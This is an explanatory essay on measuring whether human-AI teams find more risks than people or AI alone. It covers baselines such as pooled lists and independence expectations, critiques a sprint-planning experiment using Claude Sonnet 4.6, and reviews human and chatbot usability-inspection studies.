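# When human-AI teams identify more risks than people or AI alone

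## What counts as finding more than the sum of the parts

Risk identification means listing what could go wrong with a project, product or system before judging how likely or severe each risk is. Safety engineers do it for chemical plants, software teams for releases, and hospitals for new procedures. People who know the subject have long done this work, alone or in meetings. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can now write a plausible list in seconds, and some researchers report that people working with such a system list more risks, faults or hazards than either does alone. A few call the result "superadditive", meaning that the whole exceeds the sum of its parts.

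A human-AI team can list more risks than people or AI alone in two ways. The first is addition. People and the AI identify different risks, so combining their lists gives more than either started with, even if they never work together. The second is influence. An item on the AI's list may remind an engineer of a hazard that was on neither list. As far as finding risks goes, influence is the only reason to have people work with the AI rather than separately. But it can also shorten the list, because an engineer who sees a confident list from the AI may stop looking.

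### Why a list differs from a decision

Most research on human-AI teams concerns questions with one right answer, such as whether a hotel review is fake. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 experiments and separated decision tasks, in which people choose from a finite set of options, from creation tasks, in which they produce something open-ended. About 85% of the results came from decision tasks and only about 10% from creation tasks, which risk identification seems to resemble more closely.

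When a doctor thinks a mole is malignant and the model classifies it as benign, the team has to choose one answer. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, call the simplest arrangement reliance and describe it as a selector, meaning that the team's output must equal either the human's prediction or the AI's. A team listing risks doesn't have to choose. If an engineer writes "pump seal fails" and the model's list includes "operator misreads gauge", the team can keep both without working out which to trust.

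A merged list can also keep everyone's mistakes. Recall is the share of all real risks that a person, an AI or a team finds, and precision is the share of reported items that are real. Merging two lists cannot lower recall below that of either list, but it often lowers precision.

In a hypothetical plant with 40 real hazards, the people find 20 and the AI finds 12, with 6 on both lists. The people also report 5 false alarms and the AI reports 18, all different, so the people's precision is 80% and the AI's is 40%. The merged list has 26 real hazards and 23 false alarms. Compared with the people's list alone, merging raises recall from 50% to 65% but lowers precision from 80% to 53%, and somebody has to spend time dismissing the 23 false alarms. A merged list can even be less precise than either original list, if the two contain the same real hazards but different false alarms.

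(In a real plant nobody knows the 40. Researchers plant faults, ask experts for a reference list, or wait to see what goes wrong, and every recall figure is only as good as that stand-in.)

Two biases affect what people miss. Availability bias is judging by what comes to mind easily, so a team remembers what went wrong on its last project and overlooks less memorable risks. Automation bias is accepting a machine's output without enough scrutiny, which can mean leaving the AI's false alarms on a list or not searching for risks it left out. An AI-written list could plausibly reduce availability bias while causing automation bias.

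### Five baselines

Whether a team has "found more" depends on what it is compared with. The easiest standard to meet is **the average of the two parts**, which for the plant is 16 hazards. Picking one of the two lists at random would do as well on average. A team can meet this standard and still do worse than one of its members would alone. MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* gives the example of spotting fake hotel reviews, where people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. The team beat the 64% average but was less accurate than the AI alone.

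**The better part** is the larger of the two separate results, here the people's 20. Vaccaro and colleagues define *synergy* as a team result above this baseline, and *augmentation* as a team result above what people achieve alone, whether or not it beats the AI. Other researchers call synergy "complementarity". The hotel reviews show augmentation without synergy. Bird identification, from the same article, shows both, with 81% for people, 73% for the AI and 90% for the two together. The difference matters because an organisation can usually choose to use people or the AI alone. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) describes clinical data in which assisted clinicians beat unassisted ones but not the model alone, so comparing the team only with humans could lead to the wrong decision about deployment.

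Comparing a team with the better of the people or the AI alone is sensible for decisions, but it sets the bar too low for lists, because simply merging the two lists can produce a longer one. The **pooled list** combines the lists that the people and the AI made separately, counting duplicates once. If the people list 20 hazards, the AI lists 12, and 6 appear on both lists, the pooled list has 26. Psychologists who study brainstorming use the same kind of comparison, under the name "nominal group". A team that finds 23 hazards shows synergy because it beats the 20 that the people found alone, but it still finds three fewer than the pooled list.

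**The independence expectation** is the pooled recall one would expect if finding by one side told us nothing about finding by the other. Write $h$ for the people's recall and $a$ for the AI's. The people miss a share $1-h$ of the hazards and the AI misses $1-a$. If the misses are unrelated, both sides miss $(1-h)(1-a)$, and the merged list contains the rest:

$$1-(1-h)(1-a) = h + a - ha$$

With $h = 0.5$ and $a = 0.3$, this gives 0.65, or 26 of the 40 hazards. That matches the size of the actual pooled list only because the example has an overlap of 6. With the same 20 and 12 finds, the overlap could be anything from 0 to 12, and the pooled list anything from 32 down to 20.

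Real pooled lists can be expected to be shorter than the formula predicts, because some hazards are easy for everyone to find. Suppose 20 of the 40 are easy and 20 hard, that the people find 16 easy and 4 hard ones, and that the AI finds 10 easy and 2 hard ones. Even if chance alone governs the overlap within each half, the expected overlap is 8.4 instead of 6, and the pooled list shrinks to about 23.6. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) treats the same problem in decisions as error correlation, which is high when the human and the AI go wrong on the same items. If the AI is strong where people are weak, the pooled list can instead be longer than the formula predicts. *Modeling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) reached a similar conclusion about methods of finding software faults, which is that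 a combination's results depend on how good each method is and on the dependence between them. Where a study publishes item-by-item lists, the actual pooled list is the fairer comparison, since one could really have had it. The formula is useful when a study gives only the two recall figures, or as a gauge of how far the people and the AI miss the same hazards.

**The plain sum** is 20 + 12 = 32. It counts each shared find twice, so no merged list can exceed it. When the two recalls add up to 100% or more, no team can beat the sum either, because there are not enough hazards to find. The bird figures add up to 154%, so strict superadditivity was impossible there, however well the people and the AI cooperated.

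Now let a team of people and AI find 30 of the plant's hazards.

| Baseline | Formula | Value for the plant | Does a team with 30 beat it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the two parts | $(H + A)/2$ | 16 | Yes |
| Better part | $\max(H, A)$ | 20 | Yes |
| Pooled list | $H + A - \text{overlap}$ | 26 | Yes |
| Independence expectation | $h + a - ha$, times 40 | 26 | Yes |
| Plain sum | $H + A$ | 32 | No |

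Pharmacologists also ask whether two agents together do more than expected, and they define the expected effect in several ways. *Unveiling the critical roles of cellular metabolism suppression in antibiotic tolerance* describes two of them. The "highest single agent" model compares the combination with its better part, and the Bliss model compares it with the effect expected if the two agents act independently. The same drug pair can count as synergistic under one model and not the other. Tang, Wennerberg and Aittokallio (2015) recount in *What is synergy?* that researchers at a 1992 conference in Saariselkä, Finland, agreed to name the reference model whenever they claim synergy. Researchers who make such claims about human-AI teams need to do the same.

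### The bookkeeping

A simple identity connects the team's result to the two separate lists. Let $H$, $A$ and $T$ be the numbers of real risks that the people, the AI and the interacting team find, and $O$ the overlap between the two separate lists. An *interaction gain* is a real item that the team finds and that is on neither separate list; call the number of these $G$. An *interaction loss*, counted by $L$, is a real item on one of the separate lists that the team drops or never reaches. The team's list consists of whatever survives from the pooled list plus whatever is new, so

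$$T = H + A - O + G - L$$

The team beats the pooled list when $G$ is larger than $L$, but it beats the plain sum only when $G - L$ is larger than $O$. Strict superadditivity therefore requires net new finds to outnumber the duplicates. This is a strange requirement, because the more the people and the AI agree beforehand, the more the team has to discover afterwards. In the plant, 14 hazards are on neither list. To beat the plain sum of 32, the team needs a net gain of at least 7, which means finding at least half of those 14 even if it loses nothing. With no overlap, a net gain of one would be enough. So a team that doesn't beat the plain sum may still have gained a good deal from working together.

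The team with 30 has a net gain of 4. That could be 4 gains and no losses, or 12 gains and 8 losses, and the totals alone don't show which. A team with 8 losses could reach 38 by making sure that every risk on the separate lists stays in the final one, but this would not help a team with no losses.

A person cannot identify the risks of the same plant twice with fresh eyes, so experimenters often give the solo task and the team task to different people. Some of the team's apparent gains will then be risks that its human members happened to think of without the AI's help and the solo group did not. If the same people instead list risks alone first and then again with the AI, they will find some new risks just from looking a second time.

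### Matching the effort

Comparing the human-AI team with one group of people and one AI run is therefore not enough. The team has two sources of ideas, so a fair comparison would merge the lists from two groups of people or two AI runs. Suppose the plant's owner hires a second group as good as the first. If the two groups find hazards independently, their pooled recall is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.75, or 30 hazards, the same as the human-AI team in the table. Real groups would probably share blind spots and find fewer, perhaps many fewer, but one has to run the comparison to know. Two independent AI runs would find about 20 hazards, but two runs of the same model would probably overlap heavily and find fewer.

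Pharmacology has a clear example of this problem. *Analysis of drug combinations* describes two simulated drugs with identical dose-effect curves, each producing 25% of the maximum effect at a dose of 4. The expected combined effect is 50% if the effects are added and just under 44% if the drugs are assumed to act independently, so a combination with an effect of 60% would count as synergy by either standard. But a dose of 8 of either drug alone produces 91%, more than the supposedly synergistic combination.

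The comparison should also include time and money. Ferrario and colleagues object that the standard definition of complementarity is a yes-or-no test that ignores both the size of the gain and the time and money spent on the interaction. A team that finds 30 hazards in a day-long workshop has not clearly done better than people who work for an hour, merge their list with the AI's and end up with 26. The size of the gain, at least, is easy to report. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) reports a stock-ordering experiment in which the human-AI team scored 0.534, against 0.484 for the better of the two parts, a gain of about 10%. The people, the AI and the team all worked from the recommendations of a conventional ordering algorithm, so the team's gain did not come from a tool that the others lacked.

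### Where the word comes from

"Superadditive" is a term from cooperative game theory, the study of what groups of players can achieve by joining forces. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern founded the field in their 1944 book *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. As Nakayama, in *The Dawn of Modern Theory of Games*, explains, they gave every possible coalition a number, its worth, equal to what it could secure in a contest against everybody else. Gromova, Marova and Gromov (2019), in *A substitute for the classical Neumann–Morgenstern characteristic function in cooperative differential games*, state the property formally. The worth $V$ is superadditive if, for any two coalitions $S$ and $Q$ with no member in common,

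$$V(S) + V(Q) \le V(S \cup Q)$$

A game is superadditive if any two groups with no members in common are worth at least as much together as the sum of their separate worths. Theorists once made this part of the definition of worth, but now treat it as a property that some games have. If the combined worth always equals the sum, the game is additive and nobody gains from forming a coalition.

Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes a game in which some players own a right glove and others a left one. A pair is worth one dollar and a single glove is worth nothing, so two players with opposite gloves have nothing of value separately but a dollar together. Interaction gains in risk identification can arise in the same way. Suppose an AI notes that a certain solvent attacks a certain rubber, and a technician knows the pump seals are made of that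 rubber. Neither has a hazard to report until they combine the two facts.

The analogy to coalitions fails when two people find the same hazard, because coalitions can add their earnings together but a hazard found twice counts only once. Merged lists therefore tend to fall below the sum of the individual lists. To be strictly superadditive, a team has to find enough additional hazards to more than offset the duplicates.

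Much of the human-AI literature uses the language of wholes and parts for a weaker result, synergy, in which a team performs better than either member alone. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) tests for synergy. In *Cognitive Offloading in Agile Teams*, Caraeni, Shick and Lan (2026) apply the term "superadditive" to a human-AI software planning team that documented 13 risks, when people alone documented 11 and an AI alone documented 4. The team documented two more risks than people alone, but two fewer than the sum of 15.

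## An experiment in software project planning

Caraeni and colleagues counted those 13 risks at Vierra Digital, an agency of 35 to 50 people that develops software for clients. The agency works in two-week periods called sprints, which each begin with planning. The team breaks the job into a list of tasks (the backlog), estimates the size of each task in units called story points, and discusses what might go wrong. Many companies now give this work to AI tools to save hours of meetings. The researchers suspected that a team that skips the meetings doesn't think the work through, and then runs into problems it has never considered.

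### Three teams, one web page

Three teams built the same landing page for the same client. The work totaled 47 story points over three sprints, starting with technical scoping, moving through page layout, animation and connections to outside data services, and ending with browser testing and delivery. Each team had a Product Owner, who speaks for the client's priorities, a Scrum Master, who runs the process, and four developers. The teams averaged 3.2 years of experience working this way, and nobody was on more than one team.

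For the AI-only team, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 did all the planning. It wrote the backlog, estimated the tasks, forecast the team's speed, flagged risks and put the tasks in order. The six people then carried out a plan they had no say in. The human-only team planned in the usual meetings, with a dedicated discussion of risks and a round of Planning Poker, in which everyone reveals an estimate at the same time so that nobody copies a more senior colleague.

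Before each of the hybrid team's planning meetings, Claude produced a backlog, a speed forecast and a first log of risks. The team reviewed all three, checked the estimates, and then held a mandatory, structured session to identify risks and write down assumptions. The rules required the team to document risks that Claude had missed.

When each team was 40% through its second sprint, the client cited licensing concerns and asked it to replace an outside animation library with a custom-built one. The researchers timed how long each team took to recover. The client also chose the hybrid team's finished page as the favourite, without knowing who had planned which page.

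| Measure | AI-only | Human-only | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning time | 0.38 hours | 4.5 hours | 1.8 hours |
| Total completion time | 78.5 hours | 91 hours | 82 hours |
| Forecast error | 8.3% | 7.1% | 3.8% |
| Rework rate | 14.2% | 9.1% | 8.6% |
| Documented risks | 4 | 11 | 13 |
| Risk capture rate | 36.4% | 78.6% | 86.7% |
| Recovery from the client's change | 6.5 hours | 3.8 hours | 3.2 hours |
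| Total cost of delivery | $4,229 | $4,879 | $4,272 |

The AI-only plan took 23 minutes and left out seven problems that later arose. The most time-consuming was a clash between the styling framework that the AI had chosen and the component library that the client had specified. The team discovered it 60% of the way through the integration work and spent 7.2 hours debugging and redoing tasks it had already marked complete. The human-only team had listed this risk during planning and avoided the problem by spending an hour and a half checking compatibility. The hybrid team also identified the risk.

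The AI-only team identified far fewer risks than the other two teams. But the claim that people and AI together exceed the sum of their parts depends on the much smaller difference between those other two, which was 11 risks versus 13.

### Thirteen against eleven and four

Caraeni and colleagues call the hybrid result superadditive because, they say, a simple additive model would predict a capture rate between the AI's 36.4% and the people's 78.6%. But that prediction comes from averaging the two rates, not adding them. The 13 risks show synergy, but they are fewer than the sum of what the people and the AI found separately.

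The hybrid team may not have beaten a merged list either. Pooling a list of 4 with a list of 11 gives 11 risks if the AI found nothing new and 15 if the two lists have nothing in common. With two shared risks the pooled list has exactly 13. The independence expectation comes out almost the same as the hybrid's score:

$$0.786 + 0.364 - (0.786 \times 0.364) \approx 0.864$$

That is 86.4%, close to the 86.7% that the researchers report. The match is partly luck, since the two rates have different denominators, but the reported figure is still about what one would expect if the people and the AI had worked separately.

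The same point follows from the identity $T = H + A - O + G - L$. Putting in the three totals gives $13 = 15 - O + G - L$, or

$$G - L = O - 2$$

How the hybrid team compares with the pooled list depends on the overlap $O$ between the human and AI lists. The paper reports neither the overlap nor the lists needed to calculate it. If the two lists share no risks, the hybrid team found two fewer risks than the pooled list contains. If they share two, the hybrid team found as many new risks as it missed. If all four of the AI's risks were also on the human list, the hybrid team found at least two risks that were on neither list.

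### What the capture rates can bear

The breakdown by type of risk gives a clue to the overlap. The fractions in the table below use the only whole numbers that fit both the reported percentages and totals.

| Type of risk | AI-only | Human-only | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical dependencies | 20% (1 of 5) | 80% (4 of 5) | 100% |
| Client behaviour | 33% (1 of 3) | 100% (3 of 3) | 100% |
| Third-party services | 67% (2 of 3) | 67% (2 of 3) | 100% |
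| Novel or context-specific | 0% | 67% (2 of 3) | 100% |
| Overall | 36.4% (4 of 11) | 78.6% (11 of 14) | 86.7% (13 of 15) |

If the AI-only and human-only teams faced the same risks of each type, at least two risks appear on both teams' lists. The people documented every client-behaviour risk, including the one the AI documented, and each side documented two of the three third-party risks, so they share at least one of those. The pooled list therefore has at most 13 risks. The hybrid team documented at least as many risks as the pooled list, for a net gain of between 0 and 2. This is the most favourable possible reading of the published figures, and it depends on the table being accurate.

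The table's human-only column adds up, but its AI-only and hybrid columns do not. In the AI-only column, the first three types account for all 11 risks, which leaves no novel risks for the AI to miss, yet the reported rate for novel risks is 0%. With three novel risks, as in the human-only column, the overall rate would be 4 of 14, or 28.6%. Caraeni and colleagues also describe all seven missed risks as specific to the client's technical environment, but the column lists four under technical dependencies, two under client behaviour and one under third-party services. The hybrid column gives a rate of 100% for every type but 86.7% overall, which would mean that the team missed two risks.

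These may be labelling errors. Still, the researchers base most of their argument about what AI cannot do on the 0% figure for novel risks, and readers cannot reconstruct that figure from the researchers' own totals.

A second weakness is that the capture rate doesn't identify false alarms. The researchers define it as documented risks divided by risks that materialised during the work. In the AI-only condition, the total of 11 is 4 documented risks plus 7 missed ones, so the denominator seems to be everything the team wrote down plus everything that surprised it. If the hybrid team had added ten imaginary risks to its log, its score would have risen from 13 of 15 (87%) to 23 of 25 (92%). Under the written definition, taken literally, it would have been 23 of 15, or 153%. So nobody can say how many of the risks on any of the three lists were real, including the hybrid team's two extra ones.

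Prevention also complicates the measurement. The human-only team checked the styling framework early, so the clash never happened. By the literal definition, that risk did not materialise, so a team that prevents problems reduces the number of materialised risks in the denominator of its own score.

A list of problems from outside the experiment would help. In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) used one to check two hospital teams' lists of what could go wrong in giving patients two antibiotics. The hospitals' incident database contained 22 relevant incidents over three years, 13 of them of types the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the failure that staff reported most often and that neither team had thought of. An incident database is incomplete too, but its contents don't depend on what the teams wrote down.

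### Risk R13

The best evidence for interaction is R13, a risk listed by the hybrid team. The client's existing page template contained undocumented old styling rules that overrode newer ones. Caraeni and colleagues report that R13 appeared on neither of the other lists and that catching it saved an estimated 5 to 7 hours of rework. If R13 was missing from both lists, $G$ is at least 1.

But the hybrid team consisted of six different people, and one of them may have had a bad experience with an old template. Ruling this out would require a list the team made before it saw the AI's log, and the procedure did not include that step.

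There is also the structured session. The researchers credit R13 to this session and to the duty to look for what the AI had missed, while they describe the human-only team's risk discussion as unstructured and prone to availability bias. The hybrid team therefore had two things that the human-only team lacked, an AI-written log and a better meeting. A manager could get the better meeting without any AI, by handing the team a colleague's list or last year's checklist and demanding additions. A fourth team, with the structured session and no AI, would have shown how much the log contributed. (Caraeni and colleagues explain the result by the log's role as a scaffold, which is plausible, but they measured what the teams wrote down and not how they came to think of it.)

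The estimate of 5 to 7 hours is hard to reconcile with the other figures. The AI-only team worked for the same client, to the same specification, and hadn't listed R13 either. It did 11.1 hours of rework, including 7.2 on the framework clash. That leaves 3.9 hours for everything else, less than the rework that R13 supposedly causes when nobody catches it. The old rules may have been part of the same problem as the framework clash, or the AI's choice of framework may have happened to avoid them. The human-only team, which also hadn't listed R13, did only 1.2 hours more rework than the hybrid team.

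The AI may have missed seven risks simply because it lacked information about this client. The researchers instead attribute the misses to risks outside its "training distribution", the kind of material from which a model learns. But the seven include expiring login tokens, unavailable fonts and pages that break on a phone screen, which are all common problems in web development. The old styling rules, for example, were in a template that somebody could have shown the model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.6* describes a trial version that can fit an entire codebase in a single request. Caraeni and colleagues don't report their prompts or which files they supplied, so the AI's 4 risks could reflect its ability or just the information it was given.

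### One team for each method

Even if every figure is correct, each condition had only one team, so the experiment can't show whether the difference between 11 and 13 came from the planning method or from the people.

Similar teams can list different risks even when neither uses AI. In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) ran two workshops on the risks of a London service for patients taking the blood-thinning drug warfarin. Each group had three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer, and both used the same facilitators and the same diagram of the service. One group listed 61 risks and the other 72, which is 18% more, the same percentage difference as between 11 and 13 risks at Vierra Digital. The comparison is loose because the groups followed different methods and the longer list came from a session of six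 hours instead of two. Fewer than half of the risks on either list were also on the other, so merging the two would have produced roughly 100. A second human-only team at Vierra Digital might easily have added more than two risks to the first team's 11.

Software projects vary at least as much. In *Variability and Reproducibility in Software Engineering*, Anda, Sjøberg and Mockus paid four Norwegian companies to build the same web system from the same specification, and kept team size, skills and technology as similar as they could. The severity-weighted totals of defects that users later ran into ranged from 10 to 31, and only one defect turned up in more than one system. They had picked companies with very different prices, which probably widened the range. They argue that a tool's apparent effect on defects should be believed only if it exceeds the natural variation among similar projects.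 An experiment with one team per condition provides no estimate of that variation.

Caraeni and colleagues report paired t-tests, using the three sprints as their sample. A paired t-test uses the difference between two conditions in each sprint to assess whether the differences are large and consistent enough to be unlikely by chance. The resulting p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no effect. For capture rates, they report p = .007 for hybrid against AI-only and p = .013 for human-only against AI-only. For rework, they report p = .027 for hybrid against AI-only. All three values match one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the direction the researchers expected, though the researchers don't mention this choice. The usual two-tailed values are .014, .026 and .054, so the rework result would miss the conventional limit of .05.

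The reported t of 4.12 for the rework test also doesn't match the published rates, which for the three sprints are 2.3%, 20.5% and 12.9% for the AI-only team and 2.0%, 11.3% and 9.7% for the hybrid team. A paired test on these figures gives a t of about 1.6 and a two-tailed p of about .25. The researchers report no test comparing the hybrid team with the human-only team, although synergy depends on that comparison. The human-only team had less rework than the hybrid team in the first and third sprints, at 1.4% and 7.5%, and more in the second.

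More sprints would not have solved this problem, because three sprints by one team are repeated measurements of the same six people following the same approach. At best, the tests show that these particular teams differed consistently.

The researchers wrote the hybrid procedure after analysing the results of the other two conditions. That was a sensible way to design it, but it made the experiment a poor test of the procedure, because they already knew where the first two teams had gone wrong on the same project. They don't report who led the hybrid team's risk session or what that person knew. A hint as small as "think about the client's existing code" could have produced R13. Potts and colleagues, whose facilitators ran both workshops on one day, acknowledged this danger and tried to guard against it. The client had also already been through the same job with the other two teams.

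The paper's timeline is also hard to reconcile with the model's release date. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 17 February 2026, the date on the model's *System Card* (2026), and the paper appeared about eight weeks later, in mid-April. The AI-only and hybrid phases used this model one after the other, and each had three two-week sprints, so together they should have taken twelve weeks. The teams may have finished early, since 78.5 hours is only about two working weeks, but the paper includes no dates that would confirm this.

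Caraeni and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They studied one agency and one type of project, and warn that the results may not apply to large companies or to work other than web development. They held the hourly rate constant, although a firm with AI-written plans might hire cheaper developers. They call the tests on three sprints preliminary and ask for replication with larger samples. They do not list the single team per condition, the order of the phases or the lack of data on false alarms, which cast more doubt on the claim of superadditivity than the limits they do list.

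### The price of planning with people

The researchers also argue that the hybrid method adds almost no cost. The usual measure is cost per story point, and on it the AI-only team is cheaper, at $78.50 against the hybrid team's $82. (Because the rate was $47 an hour and the job was 47 points, cost per point equals hours worked, so two of the eight measures used to compare the teams are the same.) The researchers replace cost per point with a "total cost of delivery", which adds the costs of planning and rework to the cost of execution. This narrows the gap to 1.0%, or $43.24 in total.

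That 1% premium depends heavily on the cost model's assumptions. The model calculates planning cost as the hours spent planning multiplied by $47, the hourly rate for one person. If all six members of the hybrid team sat through the 1.8 hours, planning cost about $508 instead of $85, and the premium over AI-only is about 11%. The reported rework rates match rework hours as a share of total completion time to within a tenth of a percentage point. If completion time already includes rework, the model counts it twice, and removing the duplicate raises the premium to about 6%. On the other hand, Caraeni and colleagues write that their model covers the cost of recovering from the client's change, but their cost table doesn't include it. Adding it would make the hybrid method about $112 cheaper than AI-only. They also fairly point out that such a model leaves out risks that a team overlooked but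 that didn't come true this time.

The hybrid method cost less than human-only planning under all of these corrections, and that is probably the more useful comparison for an agency choosing between the two.

### The "cognitive offloading threshold"

Caraeni and colleagues use these results to develop a theory of which planning tasks to hand over to AI. *Cognitive offloading* means shifting mental work onto a tool, as people do when they write a shopping list. The researchers argue that it does no harm when the AI only formats a backlog or forecasts speed, but becomes harmful when the AI also takes over identifying risks and spelling out assumptions. They call this point the cognitive offloading threshold. Beyond it, the team receives a finished plan without a shared understanding of where it might fail.

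Their framework sorts tasks by computational complexity, or how much a task depends on processing data, and contextual ambiguity, or how much it depends on unwritten knowledge and unstated preferences. Status reports are low on both, and the AI can do them alone. Speed forecasts take a lot of computation but involve little ambiguity, so the AI produces them and a person confirms that they fit the case. Working out the consequences of a client's change is high on both, and people and AI should go back and forth. Risk identification needs little computation but a lot of context, so people lead. The AI supplies a first structure for them to question, and the team must add risks that the AI did not list.

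This advice is reasonable and fits the forecasts, which were off by 8.3% for the AI alone and 3.8% for the AI with human review. (The researchers say in their methods that they will count backlog revisions, but they report forecast error instead.) The experiment could not, however, have located the threshold empirically at risk identification, assumptions and contingency planning, as the researchers claim, because the AI-only team gave up every planning task at once. Its troubles could come from leaving risks to the AI, from leaving the estimates and the choice of framework to it, or from six people starting work on a plan they had never discussed. Finding a threshold would take a series of teams, each handing over one more task than the last.

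Caraeni and colleagues expect any threshold to shift as models improve, and ask for regular re-evaluation. Models have improved quickly since. According to the *Claude Sonnet 4.6* page from the research group Epoch AI, that model ranked 4th of 160 on the group's capabilities index at its release and has since dropped to 55th of 242. A newer model with access to the client's files might list far more than 4 risks, and the case for the human session would then depend on what people still added.

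### What the experiment supports

The best-supported result is that the unreviewed plan failed. The team that followed it ran into seven problems it didn't list, lost most of a working day to one of them, and took 71% longer than the human-only team to adapt to the client's change. This is only one team, but these gaps are much larger than the difference between 11 risks and 13, and a cautious manager could act on them.

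The hybrid result is also encouraging because starting from the AI's log did not visibly narrow what this team went on to find. If automation bias had been strong, people who started from a log with perhaps four risks might have stopped at five or six. They reached 13, in a planning process that took 1.8 hours, compared with 4.5 for the human-only team. The time saved on risk identification itself may be smaller than that difference, because the AI had already written the backlog and the team could spend more of its meeting on risks.

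It is still unclear whether the team found more risks than merging the human-only and AI-only lists would have produced. Caraeni and colleagues could largely answer this without another experiment by publishing the three risk logs, so that anyone could count the duplicates.

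## Studies that merge separate human and AI findings

Caraeni and colleagues did not report how many risks appeared on both their human-only and AI-only lists. Other researchers have counted this overlap in similar tasks. In their studies, the people and the AI work without access to each other's output, so any gain comes only from combining their findings.

### Four experts and two chatbots inspect a prototype

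Usability inspection is similar to risk identification, in that specialists go through a software design and list everything that might confuse or hinder its users. In *Will AI also replace inspectors?*, Campos, Marques and Nakamura (2025) used a prototype that two computer science students had designed for doctors and nurses in children's intensive care. Four experienced inspectors each worked alone through 16 screenshots, using a standard checklist of ten design principles. The chatbots Gemini (2.5 Flash) and ChatGPT (GPT-4o) received the same screenshots and checklist. The researchers then read every report, removed the false alarms and marked the duplicates.

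| | Four experts | Gemini | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 108 | 76 | 100 |
| False alarms | 9 | 13 | 18 |
| Repeats | 27 | 8 | 30 |
| Distinct defects | 72 | 55 | 52 |
| Precision | 91.7% | 82.9% | 82.0% |

The experts found 72 defects and Gemini found 55. They had 20 in common, so their pooled list has 107 defects, 49% more than the experts' list alone. ChatGPT found another 20 that were on neither list, for a total of 127.

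Adding Gemini's reports lowers precision from 91.7% to 88.0%. These figures are slightly high because the researchers count repeats as correct. If each defect counts once, precision falls from 89% to 83%. The drop in precision understates the extra reading, because only 35 of Gemini's 76 reports gave the experts a new defect. Another 20 described a defect they already had, 8 were repeats and 13 were wrong. Several of the chatbots' false alarms concerned things that no screenshot can show, such as whether a loading icon appears during a search. Gemini also reported that two buttons were different shades of green when they were the same colour. The experts' false alarms were more often personal wishes, such as being able to search by reviewer.

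A fifth expert similar to the other four would probably have added fewer new defects than the 35 Gemini added, because none of the four reported more than 34 distinct defects in total. However, the number of new defects per expert had not started to fall. In the order the paper lists them, the experts contributed 16, 12, 22 and 22. Each expert spent between 35 minutes and almost three hours, while a chatbot needs seconds per screenshot.

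The paper contains some slips. Campos and colleagues report a combined recall of 72.4% for the experts and ChatGPT, but their overlap table implies 100 of 127 defects, or 78.7%. They seem to have added only the 20 ChatGPT defects that both the experts and Gemini missed. They also report that 33 of the experts' defects were on at least one chatbot's list, which would make the total 128 instead of 127. They write in the introduction that the AI had higher precision, but their results show the opposite. These slips don't change the finding that the lists differed a great deal.

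A more serious limit is that a defect counted as "real" if the researchers accepted it. They did not test the prototype on doctors or nurses. Human and AI reports are also numbered differently in the published examples, so the judges could probably tell them apart.

### Estimating what everybody missed

Campos and colleagues calculate recall as a share of the 127 defects that somebody found. This leaves out defects that everybody missed, so every recall figure is too high. Ecologists face the same problem when counting animals, and one of their methods gives a rough correction.

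A biologist who wants to know how many fish live in a pond can catch 72, mark them and put them back. If a second catch of 55 includes 20 marked fish, marked fish make up 36% of the catch, and presumably 36% of the pond. The pond then holds 198 fish. This is the *Lincoln-Petersen estimate*. With $H$ and $A$ for the two catches and $O$ for the overlap, the estimated total is

$$\hat N = \frac{H \times A}{O} = \frac{72 \times 55}{20} = 198$$

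If the prototype has 198 defects, the experts' recall falls from 57% to 36%, and recall for the combined list of defects from the experts and Gemini falls from 84% to 54%.

The estimate assumes that a marked fish is as likely as any other to turn up in the second catch. For inspections, this is the same assumption that gives the independence expectation, $h + a - ha$, so the estimate cannot test it. If $\hat N$ is used as the total, $ha$ equals $O/\hat N$, and the expected pooled recall becomes $(H + A - O)/\hat N$, which equals the observed pooled recall whatever the data.

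Using the 127 known defects as the total is misleading in the other direction. With that total, if the experts and Gemini detected defects independently, they would be expected to share 31 and have a pooled recall of 75%. They actually shared 20 and had a pooled recall of 84%, which makes them look unusually complementary. But leaving out the defects that both missed tends to produce this pattern even if their misses are unrelated. The experts and Gemini overlap less than chance would predict if the true total is below 198, and more if it is above.

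| Lists merged | Shared defects | Pooled list | False alarms | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts and Gemini | 20 | 107 | 22 | 198 |
| Experts and ChatGPT | 24 | 100 | 27 | 156 |
| Gemini and ChatGPT | 18 | 89 | 31 | 159 |

The three estimates differ by up to 42 defects, but chance could explain the difference because each pair shared only about 20 defects. The true total could also be higher than all three estimates, because obvious defects increase the overlap, which lowers the estimate.

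*PRISM* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), which compared human and AI reviews of 600 machine learning papers, has the same difficulty. Human reviewers found 31% of the critical flaws, and the best of five AI systems found 64%. Another system found 35%, and the other three found fewer than the humans did. The list of flaws includes only those that a human or AI reviewer found and an AI judge accepted. The humans' recall therefore falls when a flaw on the list was found only by an AI system, but flaws that everyone missed are not counted.

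### Planted errors and a second AI

Researchers who plant errors know how many there are and can check whether two reviewers' misses are related. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, did this with AI reviewers only. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 texts (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) and then inserted five errors into each, 150 in all. Claude reviewed the texts in fresh sessions, without the conversation that had produced them. Models from two other companies also reviewed them.

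In the main comparison, one Claude review found 56 of the planted errors and one GPT-5.4 review found 64. Both reviews found 35 of the same errors, so the merged list has 85, or 56.7% of all the planted errors. Two Claude reviews merged in the same way found 64, or 42.7%.

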